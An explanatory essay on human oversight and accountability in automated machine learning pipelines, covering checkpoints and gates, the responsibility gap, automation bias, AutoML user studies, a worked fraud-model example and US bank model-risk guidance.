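# Human Oversight and Accountability in Automated Machine Learning Pipelines

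## Pipelines, checkpoints and the parties who may have to answer

A machine learning model is software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules written by a person, as in an ordinary program. A machine learning pipeline is the series of steps that turn data into a model, put it to use and keep it up to date. Data scientists used to carry out these steps by hand, and in many organisations they still do. In others, software now does most of this work, including replacing the model in use with a newer one.

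Human oversight of a pipeline means people monitor and judge what it does, and can change or stop it. Accountability means somebody has to explain the results to others who can impose consequences. Automation makes both harder. Companies automate pipelines largely to avoid waiting for people, and every human check brings back some of that delay. An organisation therefore has to decide where a check is worth the delay, and who answers for the harm that the checks miss.

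### One pipeline from start to finish

Suppose a phone company wants to predict which customers are about to cancel, so that it can offer them a discount in time. Somebody first has to define the problem, which is the step where software contributes least. They have to decide whether "about to cancel" means within a month or a year, how good the predictions must be to justify the expense, and whether a wasted discount is worse than a lost customer. Google Cloud's *MLOps* (short for "machine learning operations"), an engineering guide, places these decisions before the pipeline itself.

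Next, software pulls records from the billing and complaints databases. Each past customer also needs a label, the correct answer the model learns from, which in this case is whether the customer left or stayed. The phone company's own records supply the labels, but in other fields people have to write them one at a time, as when radiologists mark tumours on scans. Software then cleans the records, converts them into inputs for the model, and sets some aside for later tests. Even in the most automated arrangement that Google Cloud describes, data scientists still explore the data themselves before a new round of experiments.

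In training, software adjusts a model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software also selects the model. It tries many types of model and many settings and keeps whichever scores best on a measure that a person chose at the outset. A poor choice of measure therefore affects every model that follows.

Testing uses the data held out from training. Software scores the new model, compares it with the one in service, and can repeat the comparison for separate groups of customers. Google Cloud gives the example of a model like the phone company's, which may predict better than its predecessor overall while its accuracy varies widely from region to region. Release often starts with a canary deployment, in which the new model handles a fraction of live requests before it takes over the rest.

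Monitoring software then tracks the model's inputs and, where possible, its accuracy. In this case, the accuracy of a prediction about the next six months can't be measured until those months have passed. Monitoring therefore relies on signs of drift, a change in the incoming data or in the world that makes a deployed model less accurate. A rival's price cut, for example, might cause drift. Retraining runs the pipeline again on newer data. It can start at an engineer's request, on a schedule, when new data arrive, or when the monitoring software detects falling accuracy or shifting inputs.

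How much of this process a person sees depends on whether the company releases individual models or the pipeline that produces them. At Google Cloud's manual "level 0", data scientists hand a finished model to engineers, and a new version goes out perhaps a couple of times a year. At higher levels, the company releases a pipeline that trains and releases models itself. Google Cloud still suggests releasing each new version of the pipeline manually, after several successful runs in a pre-production environment. Software then validates the resulting models and puts them into service without a manual release for each one. If the pipeline retrains daily, one approval can cover more than three hundred models in a year.

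Software has also begun to handle the open-ended early steps. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta built around an agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. The agent proposes a change to one of the models that rank advertisements, plans experiments, edits the code, trains the altered model, analyses the results and drafts a proposal for launch. One such cycle takes a senior engineer days to weeks by hand. On one experimental model, the best exploration cut prediction error by 2.56 per cent relative to the existing version. The team also reports completing several times as many cycles per engineer-week as before, but gives no exact number. Meta reported both results itself.

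### Automated gates and human checks

An automated gate is a software test that blocks a step unless set conditions hold. The phone company's pipeline would have one before training and another before release. In Google Cloud's design, if an expected column is missing or contains unexpected kinds of values, the gate before training halts the pipeline so that data scientists can investigate. If the columns are intact but their statistics have shifted, the pipeline retrains the model without requiring human review. This works well when the shift comes from a rival's price cut, but badly when a billing fault has corrupted the figures, because the new model will learn the fault.

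A checkpoint is a point in the pipeline where a named person must review something and can stop or change it. The review may happen before a step, after it, or only in response to a warning.

When a step requires prior approval, the pipeline waits until someone agrees. Meta's system has four such points. A reviewer approves the agent's hypothesis or substitutes another, confirms the planned experiments and their computing budget, confirms the results and statistics before the agent writes them up, and finally revises the proposal and sends it into the company's ordinary review. Gao and colleagues defend this arrangement as a way to contain mistakes, since a mistake at one stage should go no further than the next reviewer. But software did more than reviewers to address the actual failures they list. Automated checks caught the agent's calls to functions that did not exist, and an automatic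 rule for repeating noisy experiments reduced its habit of trusting a single lucky run. The agent's proposals also passed human review at a much higher rate than the comparison group's, which could mean either that the proposals were better or that reviewers had stopped reading closely.

Review after a step lets the work go ahead and has a person examine the outcome later. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in companies, recommends that people regularly read a representative sample of all outputs, regardless of their automated test scores, to find faults that no test yet covers. Reviewing afterwards slows the work only slightly, but it allows harm to occur before anyone looks, so it suits steps that a team can undo. The phone company can absorb a week of misdirected discounts, but a week of missed diagnoses at a hospital would be much more serious.

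Under escalation, software handles routine cases and passes a case to a person when a warning triggers, for instance when a confidence score falls below a set threshold. Reviewers can then spend their time on doubtful cases, provided the warnings are reliable. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, questions that assumption. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that automated systems are often poor at assessing the limits of their own competence, and that a system may register high uncertainty but continue anyway if nobody built a way for it to hand the case to a person.

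An automated gate applies the same preset condition every time and lets through any problem that condition doesn't cover. The people doing these human checks can notice problems that nobody thought to test for, and can explain afterwards why they let something pass, but they are slower and less consistent. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, warns that continuous manual validation raises costs and mental workload, and that reviewers disagree about what is correct and what risk is acceptable. It calls for selective oversight, but lists as unsolved the questions of when to bring in a person, which cases to put first and how to settle disagreements between reviewers.

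A high volume of decisions makes the choice harder. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three oversight roles. A person who must approve every decision has the strongest control, but starts rubber-stamping as the decisions pile up. A person who watches for exceptions has to stay vigilant, and vigilance declines over time. A person who reviews only overall performance can handle any volume, but learns of individual harms late. The paper recommends combining these roles according to the stakes, with case-by-case approval for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people.

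A check also needs to be connected to the software it is meant to control. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes advisory review, where the software can proceed even after a reviewer records a rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the software can do next. The two may look identical on an organisation chart.

### Who builds, who uses, who bears the result

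*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, notes that MLOps keeps a model within technical limits but does not specify who reviews its outputs, what quality is good enough, or who is accountable once those outputs enter a client's work.

The parties who may have to answer fall into a few roles. The developer builds the model or system; the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses "provider" for nearly the same role. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The end-user operates the system or acts on its output. An affected person is someone the output is about, who may never use the system or know that it exists. If the phone company buys its model from a software vendor, the vendor is the developer, the company is the deployer, the call-centre worker who makes the offer is the end-user, and the customer is the affected person.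 A company that builds its own model is both developer and deployer. End-users can also become overseers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that chatbot companies tell users to check the answers, and that AI agents ask users for approval as they work.

Responsibility, accountability and liability are easy to confuse. Responsibility means having a task or duty to carry out. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a manager, a regulator, a professional body or a court. By this definition, a company that publishes an incident report nobody can question has disclosed the incident but is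 not yet accountable for it.

Accountability comes mostly after the event, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* stresses, so it depends on which records survive. Google Cloud recommends that a pipeline log each run's software versions, settings, timing and test results, along with who or what executed it. Such a log can show a forum what happened, but it will include people's reasons only if someone had to write them down.

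Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm. Some areas of law impose it without fault, so a company can be liable even if no one in it did anything blameworthy. An engineer may be responsible for testing a model and answer to her manager for a careless test, yet owe nothing to a customer harmed by the model, while her employer pays the compensation.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

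Several people usually contribute to a bad outcome. Suppose the phone company's model almost never offers discounts in one poor region. One person chose the measure of success, another cleaned the data, a third set the threshold at the release gate, a manager approved the pipeline, and a vendor wrote the AutoML software. Each may have done an acceptable job. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He rejected the two usual answers, assigning responsibility by rank or to the whole group, because he thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's conduct helped cause the outcome and whether they acted willingly, and then to examine the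 excuses officials offer on each point.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She added other barriers to accountability in software: developers who treat bugs as inevitable, people who blame the computer, and companies that claim ownership of a program while disclaiming liability for it.

A machine's manufacturer or operator traditionally answers for what it does, on the assumption that they can control or at least predict its behaviour. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines break this assumption. If a machine's behaviour keeps changing with experience, its makers and operators cannot in principle predict it, so nobody can fairly hold them responsible for it. Society would then have to give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional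 ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on human choices, not on the complexity of the technology. People can agree in advance who will answer for a system, or decline to release it if nobody will. Her reply has some force for a retraining pipeline. Nobody can foresee exactly how the next model will behave, but people chose to retrain daily, set the gates, and decided that no person would look at the result. They could foresee the risk in general terms, even if they could not foresee the particular error. The reply is weaker when many people made those choices, because Thompson's problem then returns.

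### Four conditions for effective oversight

An organisation may try to solve both problems by naming an overseer, but whether that helps depends on what the overseer can do. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if that person meets four conditions.

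- **Power to change the outcome.** The overseer must be able to affect the system or its results. Merely watching does not count, and neither does a stop button that fails to work. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the English exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm.
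- **Access to the needed information.** The overseer must know enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve. Complete knowledge is unnecessary. A reviewer who sees only one overall accuracy figure, however, cannot find the phone company's regional fault.
- **Self-control.** The overseer must be able to decide on an action and carry it through, which takes attention as well as freedom. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.
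- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer must want to reduce risk, with due regard for other interests. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices. Many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

Several conditions for effective human oversight can fail at once. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support, and advisers had formal authority to override it. But they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

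Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions as conditions of moral responsibility too. An organisation can assign a named person to a checkpoint while denying them power, information or a manageable workload. On their account, that person is not morally responsible for the failures they miss, but may still take the blame, becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment with a simulated oversight task that is consistent with this account. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. The experiment measured how participants saw their own role, not how responsible they were.

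The conditions are deliberately vague because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing a university admissions tool require different amounts of power and knowledge. They are better for identifying ineffective oversight than for certifying effective oversight, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much power and knowledge is enough in a given setting. The researchers also caution against using their account of responsibility as a legal test. Critics of human oversight doubt that people can often meet the conditions, and legal duties to oversee often fail in practice.

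Accountability can help or hinder oversight. Reviewers who expect to explain their conduct have a reason to stay attentive. But if they must write a report only when they override the software, agreeing with it becomes the safe choice, since they never have to explain why they agreed.

### Automation bias and the loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it affects even experts. In a 2023 experiment described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Explanations do not reliably help. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong antidepressant recommendations led to worse choices when they came with limited but easy-to-follow explanations.

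Automation bias is more likely when a system is reliable. If the software is right nearly every time, a busy person has good reason to attend to something else, and after months without a visible error they come to see checking as wasted effort. A reviewer who has approved two hundred sound models is poorly prepared to catch a bad one. Sterz and colleagues discuss having reviewers form their own judgement before they see the machine's. This seems to reduce the influence of the machine's answer, but it takes more time and, in some versions, makes people less willing to accept the system.

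In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a deeper problem. Designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She also pointed out that skills fade without practice, so an operator who has only watched for years may be inexperienced by the time something goes wrong and they have to take over. The first people to supervise an automated process use skills they learned by running it manually, but their successors will not have had that experience. A data scientist who has spent three years approving AutoML output is in a similar position when a column of raw data looks slightly odd. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment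 in training the people who watch them.

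## AutoML in companies: what people still decide when model-building is automated

AutoML automates only part of a data scientist's job. The software compares models faster than a person could, but people still have to decide what to predict, which past cases the model should learn from, what counts as a good result, and whether to put the selected model into use.

### How the search works

An AutoML tool starts with a table of past cases and a search space, which is everything it may try. The space covers ways of preparing the data, such as filling in missing values or turning dates into numbers. It also covers types of model, from simple equations to large collections of decision trees. Each type has settings called hyperparameters, such as the number of trees, which training does not adjust.

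Each combination of these choices is a candidate. The tool trains it on some of the data, scores it on cases left out of training, records the score and tries another. Three ways of filling gaps, four ways of preparing the columns, five types of model and a hundred settings for each type make 6,000 candidates. At five minutes each, one computer would need about three weeks, so tools try only a sample. Some sample at random, while others use earlier scores to guess which candidates might do better. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) note in *Fits and Starts* that most tools keep the order of the steps fixed, while some newer ones search over the order too.

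When an AutoML search scores several thousand models, the best score is partly due to luck. A careful team therefore sets aside cases that the search never uses and scores the winning model on those.

People still supply the target, labels, metric and constraints. Suppose a payments company wants software to flag customers who commit fraud. It has to decide whether the target is any disputed payment or only fraud that an investigator has confirmed. It also has to label past cases. If investigators look only at customers whom the old model flagged, the fraud they never examined enters the data as honest behaviour, and the new model learns to miss it too. The company then has to choose a metric, the score that the search tries to improve, and set constraints, such as a maximum response time or a ban on using postcodes.

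### What early users reported

For *Whither AutoML?* (2021), Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed sixteen people who had used AutoML at work. The interviews took place between October 2019 and March 2020, and the participants averaged ten years of programming experience and five of machine learning. The researchers recruited nine of them through personal connections, and each interview focused on a single task, so the study is better evidence of how experienced users worked than of how common each habit was.

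All sixteen combined automated and manual work. On average they spent about half their time preparing data, and did roughly 80 per cent of the preparation tasks by hand. Four mentioned translating a business requirement into an objective for the model, and all four did it themselves. AutoML mainly saved time, and improvements in the final model were often small. One data scientist examined fifty models in the time a manual team had needed for two or three.

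The same data scientist described target leakage, a fault that users had to know about in advance. It occurs when a column in the training data reveals the answer. At the payments company, that column could be the date on which staff closed an account for fraud. A model trained with it performs very well in tests but fails on live customers, for whom the column is still empty. In this interviewee's experience, the tool detected leakage only when a column matched the answer almost perfectly.

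Six of the sixteen went back to building models by hand for their most important projects because they had to justify the design. One, a computer vision researcher, gave a tool the top score for transparency because it logged everything, but still had no idea what the chosen model was doing. The researcher said you could not put your signature on the model and send it into production without hands-on experience.

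Crisan and Fiore-Gartland, who worked at the data-visualisation company Tableau, interviewed 17 analysts and 12 managers. Only eight of the 29 actively used AutoML, personally or through their teams. Another ten were experimenting with it, and eleven knew about it but didn't use it. The interviews pointed to three uses: speeding up experts' routine work, building rough prototypes to see whether a project was worth funding, and letting people without training in statistics or computing build their own models.

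Most of the worry was about untrained users. One manager compared careless use of such models to giving a loaded gun to a child, and wanted to restrict AutoML to data scientists. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland concluded that untrained users may have very limited ability to identify or correct errors. A manager at a telecommunications company argued for letting them try, because experts could always do better but were busy with bigger problems, and the alternative was often no model at all. However, almost everyone in the study had high expertise, so the findings mainly reflect experts' views of novices.

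The interviews also showed a tension between speed and oversight. One manager saw many opportunities for human involvement but said his industry was eliminating manual chart inspection as much as possible. Interviewees described strict approval for models with financial consequences, but found it hard to monitor the large number of models that automation made possible.

Both studies predate agents such as Meta's, so their estimates of manual work are probably out of date. Their concern about untrained users is less dated. In *Designing for Ethical AI*, a doctoral thesis on AutoML in human resources, Narayanan (2025) examined four tools with graphical interfaces and four code libraries. Narayanan checked whether each would help a non-expert find and reduce bias, then ran seven on six sets of personnel data. The eighth failed to produce a model.

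No tool gave fair results on every dataset by the thesis's measures. All seven tools gave fair results on only one dataset, which had 215 records. Several made perfect or nearly perfect predictions on it, which can mean that a model has memorised its data. Tools produced models with serious gaps between groups without warning the user, and even the better-equipped tools relied on users to set limits and act on them. Narayanan concludes that users often become fairness auditors by default, without the training for it. This broad finding is more reliable than the scores for individual tools. Narayanan describes one tool's predictions as perfect, but elsewhere reports that the same tool rejected every applicant in the same dataset. Narayanan also simulated non-expert users instead of observing them.

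### A fraud model that improves on average

A gap between groups can appear without anyone choosing it. Suppose the payments company scores 100,000 customers a month and suspends the accounts its model flags. The pipeline retrains the model every night. The current model classifies 94.0 per cent of customers correctly, and tonight's candidate classifies 94.6 per cent correctly. But among the 5 per cent of customers who regularly send money abroad, the current model wrongly flags 2 per cent and the candidate wrongly flags 4 per cent.

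| | Model in service | Candidate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94.0% | 94.6% | +0.6 points |
| Mistakes among 100,000 customers | 6,000 | 5,400 | −600 |
| Wrongful flags among the 5,000 who send money abroad | 100 | 200 | +100 |
| All other mistakes | 5,900 | 5,200 | −700 |

An automated gate that requires a candidate to match the current model's accuracy will pass this candidate. The group's wrongful flags rise by two percentage points, but the group makes up only a twentieth of the average. That alone lowers overall accuracy by a tenth of a point (0.05 × 2 = 0.1), which improvements elsewhere more than offset. With the same improvements, a candidate could wrongly flag 16 per cent of the group, or 800 people, and still reach 94.0 per cent overall accuracy.

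A per-group gate compares the old model and the candidate separately for each group on a list. It might block any candidate that raises a group's rate of wrongful flags by more than half a percentage point. This candidate raises one group's rate by two points, so the pipeline keeps the old model and alerts a member of staff.

That gate works only if somebody put the group on the list, the company can tell who belongs to it, and the test set has enough cases. In a test set of 10,000 customers, the group would have about 500 members, and its wrongful flags would rise from ten to twenty, a difference that chance could plausibly produce. If the pipeline tests dozens of small groups every night, it will block some sound models by chance.

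Someone also has to choose which gap between groups to measure. The company could compare groups by how often the model flags their members, how often it flags their honest members, or what share of the people it flags turn out to be fraudsters. Narayanan points out that a model can't equalize all such measures at once when the underlying rates differ between groups.

Once the gate has blocked the candidate, a person has to decide what to do next. The old model makes 700 more mistakes of other kinds, so keeping it also does harm. The reviewer might begin by finding out why the rate doubled. If investigators mislabelled a batch of foreign transfers, the team can correct the labels and retrain. If the labels are sound, the company could release the candidate but have an investigator confirm each flag in this group before anyone suspends an account. It could also keep the old model and accept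 the losses. No test can establish how many missed frauds would justify suspending one honest customer, so the decision belongs to someone with authority over both fraud losses and the treatment of customers.

### Five places to check

The checkpoint in this example comes just before release, which is late to discover a fault in the labels. The earliest useful checkpoint is when data is admitted, before training begins. Software can measure missing values, imbalances between groups and privacy risks. A person can check whether a column means what the team thinks it means, and whether its values would be available when the model makes a prediction. This human check catches faults that later tests may miss, because the test cases usually come from the same source and contain the same errors. Reviewing a new source might take days, but the company can limit the delay by having people review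 only new sources and changed definitions while software admits the routine nightly batches.

Reviewing the choice of metric takes a few meetings at the start of a project and again if its purpose changes, so it adds no work to each retraining. A review would be useful here because accuracy is a poor measure of fraud detection. If 1 per cent of customers commit fraud, a program that flags nobody is 99 per cent accurate and would score higher than both models in the table. A chief technology officer whom Xin and colleagues interviewed found that business colleagues often meant something quite different by accuracy from what engineers calculate, and that agreeing on a definition involved many people.

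Promotion puts a candidate model into service. A checkpoint before promotion can catch a drop in accuracy, a worse result for one group or a missing document. Automated tests take minutes, but the time for human approval depends on the reviewer. A fraud model becomes less useful while it waits, because fraudsters change their methods. Reviewers who have to approve models every night may also start rubber-stamping them. One answer is to match the checks to the risk. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes a design by Eraganeni (2026) in which high-risk models need fairness tests and human approval, while others go through lighter checks.

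A staged release, such as a canary deployment to a small share of customers, can expose problems that stored test data cannot, including slow responses or unexpected customer reactions. One interviewee at a social network insisted on a staggered release under human supervision because the model directly affected users' experience. Staging might delay the full release by days or weeks, and a small trial can still miss harm to a small group. If the fraud candidate handled 5 per cent of customers for a month, it would score about 250 people who send money abroad and wrongly flag ten of them instead of five, a difference few teams would notice.

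Rollback means putting the previous version of a model back into service. It adds almost no delay before a new model is released, and it shortens the time that harm continues after someone detects it. To roll back, the company must have kept the old model and its matching data-preparation code, and someone on duty must have the authority to switch. Rollback doesn't compensate customers for harm already done, such as a rent payment missed while an account was frozen.

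Detection is often the slow part, because labels may arrive late and the model's own decisions can prevent them from arriving at all. In the review's medical example, a warning leads doctors to intervene, the patient stays well, and nobody learns whether the warning was right. Likewise, a suspended customer cannot show that their next payment would have been honest. The payments company could instead track successful appeals and decide in advance how many would trigger a rollback.

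### Rules as code, audit logs and model registries

Engineers can write the conditions for promotion as rules that software enforces, a practice called policy as code. The payments company's rule might block a candidate if any listed group's wrongful flags rise by more than half a point, or if the file lacks an approval from the head of fraud. When a candidate is ready, the pipeline sends its test results, data version and approvals to a program called a policy engine, which checks them against the rule and allows or blocks the promotion.

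Butt, Iqbal and Arshad (2026), whose work the review covers, propose that such gates fail closed, so that missing evidence blocks a model just as a bad result would. Nweke and Yeng (2026) link each legal obligation to a technical control, a test and the evidence the test produces. If engineers keep the rules under version control, anyone who loosens a threshold leaves a record of the change.

Somebody still has to translate a principle into a number. The review calls this difficulty the policy-to-code gap. A fairness requirement does not specify what to measure or when to intervene, and people interpret it differently. The half-point limit in the fraud example remains a judgement even after an engineer writes it into a file. Policy as code can also require a named person's approval, but the approval does not show that the person read what they approved.

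An audit log records the pipeline's runs and approvals in order. A model registry lists model versions. Each entry should identify the data, code and settings behind a version, its test results, and whether it is a candidate, in service or retired. With both, the company can find out which version was used to suspend a given customer in March and who put it into service. Some systems also store a hash, a short digital fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If someone alters the model between approval and release, the released file's hash will no longer match the stored one.

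Everyday practice lags well behind these designs. According to the review, Foalem and colleagues (2025) analysed 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. The developers mostly logged training scores and system performance, and rarely kept fairness measures or results for separate groups. Zampetti and colleagues (2026) analysed 53,925 open-source repositories and found far more use of lightweight tools for tracking experiments than of tools for monitoring drift. Open-source code may not represent what companies do internally, but the pattern makes sense because tracking helps the developer immediately, while monitoring takes extra work and mostly benefits other people later.

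### Controls that don't connect

The review, by Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde of the University of Calgary, gathered research on putting principles such as fairness and accountability into practice in machine learning pipelines. They retrieved 2,590 records from six databases, removed duplicates, screened the titles and abstracts of the remaining 2,131, read 455 papers in full and kept 29. They added eleven by following citations and four from recent conferences, for a total of 44.

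Two reviewers screened the papers and often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.43 on titles and abstracts and 0.28 on full papers. They settled their differences by discussion, but another pair might well have kept different papers from these 44. The criteria also required a concrete mechanism, method or tool and excluded purely conceptual work, which favours papers that propose something to build.

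The central finding is that existing mechanisms detect, document or govern separate parts of a model's life, but rarely connect monitoring, records, human accountability and evidence of compliance. In the payments company, a monitoring team might see appeals rising while the engineers hold the registry and the approval is in a manager's email. Each team has done its part, but nobody has the job of tracing the appeals back to the decision to promote the model, so Thompson's problem of many hands arises despite the company's many controls.

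The studies were also spread unevenly across the stages of development, with 34 entries for deployment and one for data labelling. The research has therefore concentrated on controls that come after labelling, which is one of the most consequential human choices because AutoML cannot repair bad labels. Human oversight also received relatively little attention. Many papers acknowledged the need for review, but fewer specified who was responsible or how a reviewer's decision would re-enter the pipeline. The selection criteria may partly explain this, since research on how organisations assign responsibility often proposes no tool. Many of the 44 studies offered designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them over long periods in production.

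More monitoring does not close the gap by itself. Leest and colleagues (2026) found that badly calibrated systems produce many alarms with little indication of what they mean, and that some teams respond by ignoring the monitoring or switching it off. A registry for medical imaging run by the American College of Radiology comes closer to a connected system. Software extracts likely diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an AI model's output. When they differ, clinical administrators inspect the cases and feed their findings back into the monitoring. The extracted diagnoses can themselves be wrong, so somebody has to check that software too.

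### Who answers for a model its user could not have built

Suppose an analyst with no training in machine learning built the fraud model. She uploaded a spreadsheet, started the search and published the top-scoring model. When a customer asks why the company suspended their account, she can't explain the model, but she can say which records she uploaded, what she asked the tool to predict, which warnings appeared and who told her to publish. A manager can fairly hold her accountable for those choices. But she was not an effective overseer in Sterz and colleagues' sense, because she did not know enough to look for a doubled error rate in a small group.

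Her employer gave her the tool and let its output reach customers without review by a qualified person. Whoever made that decision could have seen the risk without expertise in machine learning, and should answer for it. The vendor chose the default metric and decided whether the tool would show results by group. An untrained user is likely to leave the defaults alone, so the vendor has some responsibility for what she overlooked, although its legal position depends on how laws such as the EU AI Act classify it.

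Trained users can end up in a similar position. One of Xin and colleagues' interviewees worked on fraud detection at a large retailer and had seven years' experience of machine learning. This person described deploying the best of some 300 algorithms without reading up on all the details. The interviewee found it basically impossible to explain to business colleagues how the model decided on a transaction. When asked whether an AutoML model deserved as much confidence as an equally accurate, manually built one, the chief technology officer said it depended on who had used the tool.

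A company can let anyone build a candidate model but allow only people able to find fault with it to put it into service. For a rough prototype, or a forecast where 80 per cent accuracy is good enough, this review might cost more than the mistakes it prevents. A model that suspends people's accounts warrants the review, preferably by someone who did not build it, as bank regulators came to expect.

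## Bank models: independent review before use

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, how much to charge and how much capital to hold against losses. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance that made review by someone other than the developer the central check on these models. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with a shorter document, SR 26-2, which keeps independent review as a principle but gives examiners less power to insist on it.

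Both documents deal with model risk, the possibility of harm from decisions based on a model. The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) attributes this risk to errors in a model or to misuse of a sound one, such as applying a model built on homeowners' records to students. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article, traces SR 11-7 to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how much losses would coincide, and too few people independently challenged those models.

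### Effective challenge

The regulators call this kind of review "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, knowledgeable people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. In 2011 they said it depended on incentives, competence and influence. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) restates these as requirements that the reviewer have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change.

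Reviewers need expertise in the business as well as the mathematics. A statistician who knows nothing about lending might miss target leakage from a column that the bank fills in only after it grants a loan.

Under the 2011 guidance, independence generally meant that reviewers had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could run some of the tests, provided an independent person reviewed their work and did further checks. The regulators also suggested tying reviewers' pay and appraisals to the quality of their reviews. They didn't want banks to rely on the model's users, who are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For instance, if a model underestimates defaults, the lending team can approve more loans and may see no reason to complain.

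A reviewer's standing comes from formal authority, rank and support from senior managers. Under the 2011 guidance, a practical sign of standing is a record of cases in which the bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of a reviewer's findings.

These requirements resemble three of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight: power, information and fitting intentions. Neither document says much about the fourth condition, self-control, which depends on attention and a manageable workload. The 2011 guidance calls for "appropriate resources" for validation but doesn't say how many models one person can review properly.

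### One credit model from development to audit

Suppose a bank wants a model to estimate the chance that a personal loan applicant will default within two years. The 2026 guidance calls for clear roles but doesn't specify them, so this example follows the more detailed division of work from 2011.

The head of consumer lending is the model owner and is accountable for how the model performs and how the bank uses it. The developers start with a written statement of purpose, then choose the data, build the model, test it and document it. Their documentation should let someone unfamiliar with the model understand how it works and where it may fail, although clear documentation doesn't prove that the developers understand the model themselves.

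A separate team of validators then examines the model, and can challenge the developers and take its findings to more senior staff. The guidance lets each bank decide who gives approval. In this bank, a model risk committee reads the validators' report and approves the model for loans of up to $15,000, because the bank has few records of larger ones. Risk-control staff enforce that limit and have the authority to restrict the model further. These powers make the review an effective gate in Jarmak's sense rather than just advice.

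Once the model is in use, control staff monitor it and record how often loan officers override it. Under the 2011 guidance, the model probably needs revision if officers override it often or if their decisions consistently turn out better than its recommendations.

Internal auditors check whether reviews happened on time, whether validators had the skill and standing to object, and whether the bank's list of models is complete. They do not validate the models again, and an auditor who helped validate models should not assess the overall system of oversight. Senior managers assign competent staff, act on problems and report to the board of directors, which is ultimately responsible.

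The bank's model inventory records who developed and validated each model, when reviews took place and what restrictions apply. This eases the problem of many hands. If defaults rise unexpectedly, an examiner can ask the developers about the data, the validators about what they tested, and the owner about why the bank kept using the model.

### The three parts of validation

Validation checks whether a model works as expected for its intended purpose. Both versions of the guidance divide it into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

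Validators assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, data and assumptions. As with the suspended customers in the fraud example, the bank can't know whether applicants it refused would have repaid, so the model may be unreliable for people like them. Validators can also make small changes to the inputs. If a 1 per cent fall in an applicant's income raises the predicted risk of default from 4 to 9 per cent, the model is probably unstable. The 2026 guidance suggests that measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models may be more practical for machine learning models that have little theory to examine.

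Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 4 per cent chance of default, which implies about 400 defaults, but 520 defaulted. If defaults were independent, the total would usually fall within about 40 of the prediction. But a recession can push many borrowers into default at once, so the validators have to find out whether the model left out something important or the economy changed.

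Even then, the model may rank borrowers correctly from safest to riskiest. That might be enough for choosing between applicants, but it isn't enough for setting interest rates, which depend on the actual level of risk. For this reason, the 2011 guidance recommends several kinds of test. It also recommends early-warning measures for models with long forecasts. The bank has to wait two years for a full result, but it can count missed payments in the first three months.

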